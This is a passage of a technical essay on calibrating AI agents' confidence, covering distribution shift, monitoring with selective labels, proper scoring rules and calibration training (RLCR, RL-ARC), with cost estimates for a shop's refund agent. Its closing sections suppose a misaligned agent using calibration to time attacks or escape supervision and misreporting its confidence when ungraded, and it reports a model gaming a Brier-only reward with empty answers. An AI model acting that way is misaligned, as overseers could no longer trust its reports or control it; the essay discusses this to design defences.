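A change in the mix of inputs does no harm if every score is the true probability for its own case, but it can do harm when one score covers different kinds of case. Earlier, a calibrated score of 0.7 covered equal numbers of long-standing customers (90% due a refund) and new accounts (50% due). If a sale raises the share of new accounts to 80%, only 58% of these requests are due a refund. The 0.7 should now rank below a calibrated 0.65 that covers only one kind of customer, so the ranking is wrong as well as the probability. Separate scores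 of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two groups would have stayed correct. Grouping loss can therefore make scores miscalibrated when the mix changes, even if it did no harm before.

Separate scores don't help when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. For example, a refund may once have been due in 90% of cases with a convincing photograph and now be due in only 60%, even though the photographs look the same.

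### Missing data and changed circumstances

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the condition under which a system that acts only above a confidence cut-off never becomes less accurate when the cut-off rises. For any two confidence levels a < b, the system must be right no more often, on average, in cases from a up to b than in cases at b and above. Raising the cut-off from a to b drops the cases in between, which improves accuracy if the system was right less often in those cases.

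Raising the cut-off can improve accuracy among the remaining answers even when the scores rank some groups in the wrong order. Suppose equal numbers of answers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and 70%, 60% and 95% of them are right. The two lower groups are in the wrong order, but accuracy still rises from 75% to 77.5% to 95% as the cut-off moves up. If only 55% of the top group were right, accuracy would fall from 62% to 55%.

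Doku argues that whether the condition holds depends on why the system is uncertain. The system may have too little data, as with a new customer, or circumstances may have changed, as with a regular customer whose habits shift. A count of past observations is a good confidence score for the first problem but does little to detect the second.

Doku tested this on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted ratings and abstained where it had the least data on the user or the film. In one test the users were new, and in another the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error, in stars) on the remaining predictions.

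| Test | Confidence score | No abstention | 10% abstention | 25% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings | Number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings | Time since last ratings and rating frequency | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings | Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |
| Later ratings | Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |

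On later ratings, abstaining on the quarter with the least data left a larger error than not abstaining. Refitting the cut-offs on recent ratings didn't help. Doku reports a slightly higher average error with refitting, but that difference comes from the first block of ratings, which had no earlier block to refit on. In the other three blocks, the errors with and without refitting were within 0.001 of each other at 15% abstention. I would expect this if the order is wrong, since a new cut-off doesn't change the order.

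The differences are small, about a hundredth of a star, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence on changed conditions comes mainly from this one dataset. The evidence supports trying a different confidence score when conditions change, but it is too limited to show that counts generally fail.

Doku also tested the common practice of training a classifier to predict "exceptions", here the 5% of predictions with the largest errors. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training ratings to 0.62 on later ratings, and to 0.61 on new users and on new films. Doku attributes the fall to the change in the data. But the rating model had been fitted to the training ratings, so its errors on them would differ from its errors on any new ratings, even ones from the same period. Without a test on held-out ratings from the same period, we can't tell how much of the fall the change in the data caused.

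### Moving a language model's confidence to a new task

An agent's developer may train a confidence predictor on public benchmarks and then use it on a customer's tasks. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, measured how ranking and calibration change when the task changes. Their predictor is a logistic regression on features of the token probabilities from an agent's whole run, such as certainty at the first and last steps. The table compares a predictor trained on another task with one trained on the test task.

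| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, other task | AUROC, same task | ECE, other task | ECE, same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | HotpotQA (linked facts) | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate science) | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |

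On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred predictor ranked as well as the other predictor, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that multiple-choice questions lead to a different style of reasoning. A much lower success rate could also explain the result, because it would ruin calibration without changing AUROC. If so, the base-rate correction would remove much of the calibration error, but the researchers didn't test this. On GPQA, both ranking and calibration got worse, so that correction wouldn't be enough.

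Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also found that ranking held up on new questions while calibration did not. Their predictor looks for spikes of uncertainty within an answer. They trained it on three question sets and tested it on a fourth. When the fourth was TruthfulQA, where the model got only 86 of 817 questions right, AUROC was 0.659, about the same as with training on TruthfulQA itself (0.654). But the Brier score worsened from 0.091 to 0.212, more than twice the 0.094 from always predicting the average success rate.

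Ranking can get worse when inputs change. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a predictor on the internal activations of Qwen3 8B as it answered questions in French, then used it in other languages. On one set of Japanese questions, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.87 for a predictor trained on Japanese. The researchers conclude that ranking gets worse with distance between languages, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs. But differences in accuracy can't explain all their calibration results. On one set of Russian questions, ECE was 0.42, although the model's accuracy was 22%, close to its 27% in French. By the formula above, that difference shifts any probability by at most 7 points.

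The predictor that does best on its training task may not be the best one to use on a different task. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features in *From Signals to Transfer*. Raw activations and attention patterns were hard to beat on the training task but lost much of their lead on other tasks, where the performance of more compressed features dropped less. Retraining needn't take many labels, since 128 to 256 graded answers were enough to reach most of the attainable AUROC on a task.

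If no labels from the new task are available, labels from a related task can improve calibration. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one set of factual questions lowered ECE on others by an average of 13.9 percentage points but raised AUROC by only 0.2 points. The correction helped less when the question sets differed more.

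The tools and documents that agents use can also change. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) reports that after such a change, cut-offs calibrated only on the prompt or the final answer let too many failures through, while cut-offs based on the agent's whole run performed better.

### What to monitor

The shop can watch the average score and the share of flagged requests with almost no work. A sudden change in either is a reason to grade new cases. But stable figures don't show that the scores are still right, because AI-generated photographs could make the scores wrong without changing either figure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats such monitoring as a trigger for a new audit, not as proof that earlier guarantees still hold.

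Only labels can provide that evidence, and they have to include requests the agent didn't flag. Suppose the agent flags 500 of 10,000 requests a month, and the fraud team finds 100 frauds among them. If another 20 frauds go unflagged, the agent misses 17% of all frauds. If a new kind of fraud then raises the number of unflagged frauds to 200, the agent misses 67%, but the team still finds 100 frauds among 500 flagged requests. Labeling 500 random unflagged requests would reveal the change, because the expected number of frauds in that sample rises from about 1 to more than 10.

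This problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. If only the patients doctors select for a definitive test get a firm diagnosis, estimates of a model's accuracy can be wrong for everyone else. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that such data can't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions.

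Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, found the same difficulty in deciding which changes to an AI product to release. A company might release a new version of a support agent if it scores well offline, reject it if it scores badly, and run a live experiment only if the score falls in between. The company then no longer learns whether high offline scores lead to more solved problems. Schultzberg proposes also running experiments on a random fraction of the clear cases.

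The sample can include a larger share of some kinds of cases than others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a standing sample of ordinary, flagged and borderline cases, with a record of the cut-off and grading rules in force at the time. The shop could grade 20% of requests near the cut-off and 2% of the rest, chosen at random within each group. To estimate rates for all requests, it would count each graded case near the cut-off as 5 and each other graded case as 50.

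With these labels, the shop can check ranking and calibration separately. If the AUROC has not fallen but the probabilities are off, it can refit the scale or move the cut-off. If the AUROC has fallen, the incoming cases may be harder to tell apart, or the score may be missing something that now matters. Comparing results for the same kinds of request before and after the change helps show which explanation is right. For very rare harms, a random sample of practical size will contain too few cases for either check, so the shop also needs to test the system on known dangerous commands.

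## Where calibration training pays off

Most of the remedies so far leave the model unchanged and correct, replace or reinterpret its scores. A developer can also train the model to report calibrated confidence. This takes much more computing and many more graded answers than fitting a cut-off, so it is worth doing only where less demanding remedies leave a lot of regret.

### Why a reward for right answers favours guessing

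Developers usually train a model to reason by giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0. The model therefore gets the most reward by answering every question, even when it has a 1% chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests of language models reward guessing over abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 24 right, while another gets 22 right, gets 28 wrong and abstains on 50. The first model has the higher accuracy over all 100 questions, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −52 and the second −6.

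One proposal is to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, as in Moon's tests. A model that knows the penalty can guess when a wrong answer loses no points and abstain when it loses many, so one model can do well at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, the best model for one penalty will usually not be the best for another.

The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests whether this would change which models developers choose. Four frontier models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would drop it. When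 the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so that result is for a slightly different method.)

A stated penalty still tests only one threshold at a time. An agent whose stakes change with every request needs a probability it can compare with any threshold, and the training reward for that probability has to be designed carefully.

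### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.7 and the model states a confidence of q. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), its expected value would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so training would push the model to state a confidence of 1.

A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score, which squares the distance, is one. With a = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected value is

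E[(q − a)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at q = p. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the plain distance but replaces the outcome with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. This also avoids the push toward certainty. But every attempt at a question then has the same target, which helps in choosing which questions to pass to a larger model and doesn't help in telling a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

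Averaged over many cases, the Brier score splits into two parts. If π_s is the share of cases with score s and c(s) is the value of the calibration curve there,

Brier score = Σ_s π_s (s − c(s))² + Σ_s π_s c(s)(1 − c(s)).

The first part measures miscalibration. The second is low when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so that c(s) is close to 0 or 1. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) traces this split to Murphy (1973) and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983).

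The two models from the first section show why one needs to look at both parts of the Brier score. Model A, which assigns 0.7 to every decision, scores 0.21, all of it from the second part. Model B, which assigns 0.99 to right decisions and 0.98 to wrong ones, scores 0.288, all of it from the first part. Model A has the better score, although recalibration would reduce Model B's to zero and leave Model A's unchanged. When training improves a model's Brier score, recalibration with a few hundred labels might have produced the same gain.

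### RLCR, step by step

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add the Brier score to the usual reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

An agent that states 0.9 confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. With 0.5 confidence, it scores 0.75 if right and −0.25 if wrong.

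One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, because those are perfectly calibrated. The expected reward rules this out. Using the formula above,

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best stated confidence q is p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

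Both terms of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model gave empty answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is risky even when combined with the reward for right answers, because an honest answer then gets less reward than a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence unless p is above about 0.65. In a small guessing game where even the best guess was usually unlikely to be right, a model trained this way stopped guessing. On ordinary questions this didn't happen, though accuracy was slightly lower than with RLCR.

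*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards are safe from this trick. Doubling the weight on the Brier term, for example, is unsafe because an honest answer then has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The paper also proves that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over many thresholds always gives a safe reward.

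RLCR's reward turns out to be such an average. Read a stated confidence of c as a promise to answer at every threshold below c. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong one loses ∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = c², exactly as in RLCR.

This training will be weak for probabilities near 0 or 1. Only 1% of the total weight is on thresholds above 0.9. A model that states 0.99 when the true probability is 0.97 loses 0.0004 of reward, but the error costs the shop $30 on every espresso machine request. If a harm has a probability of 0.002 and the model states 0.0005, it loses about two millionths. Tan and colleagues include a reward that in effect weights every threshold equally. Under that reward, stating 0.99 instead of 0.97 loses 0.013, about 32 times as much. A developer who expects high stakes should prefer something like that, although it causes some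 underconfidence elsewhere.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correct answers on HotpotQA and six other question sets, from trivia to mathematics.

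| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
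| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's ECE equaled its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model that always claimed to be certain would produce this match, and also the AUROC of 0.50. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Simpler methods could have achieved much of this gain. RLCR lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21. Assigning every answer from the ordinary model a confidence of 0.63, its average accuracy, would have lowered the score to 0.63 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.23. The token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers even ranked them better than RLCR did, at 0.72 against 0.69. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, but recalibration can fix that, and the main comparison doesn't include a recalibrated version.

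The case for RLCR is stronger on the other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.68, while none of the alternatives exceeded 0.60, and recalibration can't close a gap in AUROC. But its ECE of 0.21 was only slightly better than the classifier's 0.24, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on new tasks is still often poor.

Training on mathematics gave less favourable results. On mathematics questions, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers much better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). That gap closed when the model saw examples of written uncertainty analysis before RLCR. However, this also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model now tended to put numbers in its answers to questions unrelated to mathematics. Adding one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

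The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The ordinary model still had an ECE of 0.34 when the researchers asked it for the same analysis.

### A later method

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second confidence, in its reasoning as well as its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls with the squared gap between the two numbers. If the answer is wrong, it falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. They trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematical benchmarks and six others. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

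| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary training, outside estimator | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The pattern resembles what Damani and colleagues found. On familiar tasks, an outside estimator ranks answers at least as well as a model trained for calibration, but on new tasks the estimator falls behind. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, though, no method ranked answers on new tasks much better than chance. RL-ARC's AUROC there was 0.54, so training had mostly corrected the scale of its confidence scores.

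RLCR also lost more accuracy in these tests than in the original ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 52.1% of the mathematics questions correctly after RLCR training, compared with 59.5% after ordinary training and 56.7% after RL-ARC. The proof that RLCR favours the most accurate answer applies to a model that maximises the reward, and a finite training run may stop well short of that maximum.

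RL-ARC's extra terms have the side effect of making the reward improper, which could explain part of its success. If both terms have a weight of 1 and an answer is right half the time, a stated confidence of 0.4 gets the highest expected reward. Models are usually overconfident on new tasks, so a push toward understatement lowers their ECE there. The same push would make calibration worse on a task where the model was already calibrated.

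### What the cheaper remedies leave

When graded answers are available, recalibration corrects the scale of confidence scores about as well as training does. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to the stated confidence of small models on half of the graded answers and tested it on the rest. Across four combinations of model and question set, the ECE fell from 0.18–0.57 to 0.01–0.04. Temperature scaling was much less reliable, leaving an ECE of about 0.3 in two of the four.

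In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling with 1,000 labels per dataset also reduced calibration error greatly, often from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but it squeezed the scores into a narrow range near the average. The paper prefers temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking, but Platt scaling does too as long as its fitted slope is positive. The slope was positive in all 22 model-task combinations in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Bunching after recalibration may only mean that the original scores carried little information.

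However, recalibration can't remove grouping loss. Suppose that at a score of 0.9, the true probability is 0.9 for refunds on the shop's own stock but 0.6 for refunds on goods from outside sellers. If the two kinds are equally common, a single recalibration curve changes the score to 0.75 for both.

One option is to recalibrate only the cases on which the agent will act. Fisch and colleagues train a selector that abstains where the model's confidence is unreliable. In lung cancer screening, their main example, a prediction of "no cancer" for a patient with a 30% risk will probably be right, but the doctor still needs to know the risk. The selector should therefore keep that case if the 30% figure can be trusted. Compared with abstaining on the least confident cases, their selector lowered calibration error by 18% to 25% across levels of coverage.

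Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, train the selector and the recalibration curve together, so that the selector drops the cases the curve can't fit. Fitting such a curve typically takes a few hundred to a few thousand labels and doesn't change the underlying model. In the shop, the selector would pass requests about outside sellers to a clerk, and the agent could rely on a probability of 0.9 for the rest.

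This remedy suits decisions that use the probability itself. It can be wasteful for a decision with one fixed cut-off, as Zollo and colleagues show with two groups of predictions that both score 0.7. If 99% of one group and 70% of the other are right, a selector that optimizes only for calibration rejects the more accurate group. A shop that already knows which requests involve outside sellers can fit a second calibration curve for them instead of abstaining.

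### Estimating the payoff

The regret that remains after the cheapest remedy limits what training can add. If R is that regret per decision, N the number of decisions before the next model replaces this one, and C the extra cost of training, then

payoff of training ≤ N × R − C.

C should include the cost of computing, graded training questions, longer responses, and retesting the changed model. RLCR used 20,000 questions with known answers and 32 attempts at each, for a total of 640,000 attempts. Most of this adds no expense for a developer who is already training a model to reason, because only the reward and the response format change. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't train it this way.

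In the first case, the shop handles 100,000 kettle requests a year at a fixed threshold of 0.8. Half of them score 0.93, but refunds are due on only 70% of that half. With raw scores, the agent pays those requests and loses an average of $7.50 on each, or $375,000 a year. The cheapest remedy is to move the cut-off using 100 graded requests, which locate the right point to within about 4 percentage points. If the cut-off is off by 4 points, the agent takes the wrong action on requests with true frequencies between 76% and 80%, at an average loss of $75 × 0.02 = $1.50. If 5% of requests fall in that range, R is $0.075 and the remaining loss is $7,500 a year.

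Even if training that cost $20,000 removed the entire $7,500 loss, the shop would be $12,500 worse off. Grading another 300 requests at $3 each would cost $900 and halve the error in the cut-off. That would halve both the number of wrong actions and the average loss from each, which reduces the total loss by three quarters and saves about $5,600.

This calculation covers only miscalibration. Training the agent might also help it separate good requests from bad ones, but an alternative is to train an outside predictor, which can be quick. Terven and colleagues trained their selector in under 40 minutes.

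In the next example, the stakes vary. A vendor sells the agent to 500 shops, which together handle two million requests a year at many prices. The vendor has fitted one recalibration curve at a few pilot shops. Requests at the other shops are different, and a recalibrated score of 0.90 there corresponds to a true probability of 0.80. The agent then wrongly pays for items with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90, which are priced from $60 to $135. Paying for an item that costs x dollars loses 0.2x − 12 dollars more than refusing, or $7.50 on average if prices are spread evenly over that range. If 10% of all requests have this score and a price in this range, R is $0.75 and the total is $1.5 million a year.

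If training costs $200,000, its payoff is at most $1.3 million, and realistically less. On new tasks, RL-ARC had about a third less calibration error than the outside estimator. A similar reduction here, from 10 points to 6.7, would lower R to $0.40 and save $700,000, leaving $500,000 after training costs.

Buying labels looks like a better investment than training. Grading 200 requests with scores near 0.90 at each of the 500 shops would cost $300,000. That would be enough to estimate the true frequency to within about 3 points and reduce R to about $0.10, for a net gain of about $1 million. Correct probabilities are valuable when stakes vary, but training isn't necessarily the best way to get them.

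### When training is the better remedy

Training has its clearest advantage where nobody can grade cases at the point of use. A shop may learn months later whether a refund was due, customers may bring tasks that no one foresaw, or privacy rules may keep the outcomes from the vendor. Both sets of experiments support training here, mainly because it improved the ranking on new tasks with most of the models tested. The remaining ECE of roughly 0.2 is far too large for an agent that has to compare its confidence with a threshold of 0.9. Training without local labels therefore helps much more with deciding which cases deserve attention than with deciding whether a particular expensive action is safe. *SupportCal* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate without labels, and if such methods work on unfamiliar tasks, training will lose some of this advantage too.

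When labels are missing, the case for calibration training is stronger if the stakes vary, because a single conservative cut-off can't then replace a calibration curve. The vendor above could tell every shop to require a score of at least 0.97 before paying a refund, but shops would then refuse many refunds they owe on cheap items.

Another reason to train is that an agent may need its confidence while it is still reasoning, which is too early for software that corrects the confidence after the agent has finished. Suvarna and colleagues point out that an agent has to judge its chance of success to decide how many turns to take, how hard to think, and when to call a stronger model. The three models they tested predicted less success on the harder of two benchmarks, but their predictions fell by less than their success rates.

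Even here, a simpler alternative to calibration training is to put a corrected estimate in the prompt, as Ding and colleagues did in Calibrate-Then-Act. That is enough if the estimate stays accurate throughout the task. But if the agent discovers halfway through that the order record is missing, it needs a new estimate and may also have to compare several possible answers it has only just thought of.

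To compare answers, an agent needs confidences that are consistent across them. If it gives 0.7 to "the refund is due" on one attempt and 0.6 to "the refund is not due" on another, the two add up to 1.3 when they should add up to 1. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR's confidences in conflicting answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA. On other tasks they still exceeded 1, but by less than after ordinary training. Weighting votes among several sampled answers by confidence was also more accurate than a plain majority vote. Neither RLCR nor RL-ARC has yet shown such gains on long tasks with tools, where this use of confidence would matter most.

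### If stated confidence doesn't control what the agent does

Calibration training rewards a model based on its stated confidence, but the model may still act when that confidence is low. In the RiskEval tests, models kept answering under penalties that should have made them abstain. Kumaran and colleagues show that changing a model's internal confidence changes how often it abstains, but they also found that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of a richer internal signal. Training could therefore correct the stated confidence without changing the part of the signal that controls the decision.

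For a refund or any other single decision, the shop can avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the number with the threshold. Software can't do this for choices inside the agent's reasoning, and those are the choices that make training worthwhile. To improve them, the developer has to reward the choice as well as the number, for example by training with stated penalties that vary by question.

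Rewarding abstention at one fixed rate is a poor substitute for calibration training. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then asked it for its confidence. Its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The fixed reward had taught the model only whether its chance of being correct was above or below 0.5. With any training method, developers can check the result by changing the stakes in the prompt and counting how many actions change.

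### If the agent is misused or misaligned

An agent that knows its own limits is also better at doing harm, as in Barkan and colleagues' example of a cyberattack. Suppose being caught is nine times as bad for the attacker as success is good, so an attack is worthwhile only if its probability of success is above 0.9. An agent that estimates this probability at 0.93 when it is really 0.70 will attack, and defenders will catch it 30% of the time. A calibrated agent would wait for a better opportunity. Calibration would also help an agent that had acquired its own goals and was looking for a chance to escape supervision.

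Leaving agents overconfident is a poor defence against this, because overconfidence also causes mistakes in honest tasks, which are far more common. It also does little to stop a human attacker, who can record a few hundred attempts and fit a cut-off to the agent's raw scores as easily as the shop can. The objection is stronger in the case of a misaligned agent acting alone, which may have no graded record to learn from.

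This is a reason to keep the correction outside the model wherever that works just as well. If the recalibration curve and the cut-off are in software the agent can't read, the shop can use accurate probabilities without giving them to the agent. In the kettle example, this is also cheaper. When the agent needs calibrated confidence in its own reasoning, the model itself has to be calibrated. The developer can at least measure, before release, whether training on harmless tasks has also improved the model's predictions about which attacks would succeed.

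A misaligned agent could also misreport its confidence. A proper scoring rule gives a model an incentive to report its true confidence only if the model is trying to maximise the reward and someone grades the case. An agent that could tell when nobody was grading would have no such incentive to be honest about a dangerous command. A guardrail should therefore get its probability of harm from a separate system and treat the agent's own confidence as one more input that might be false.
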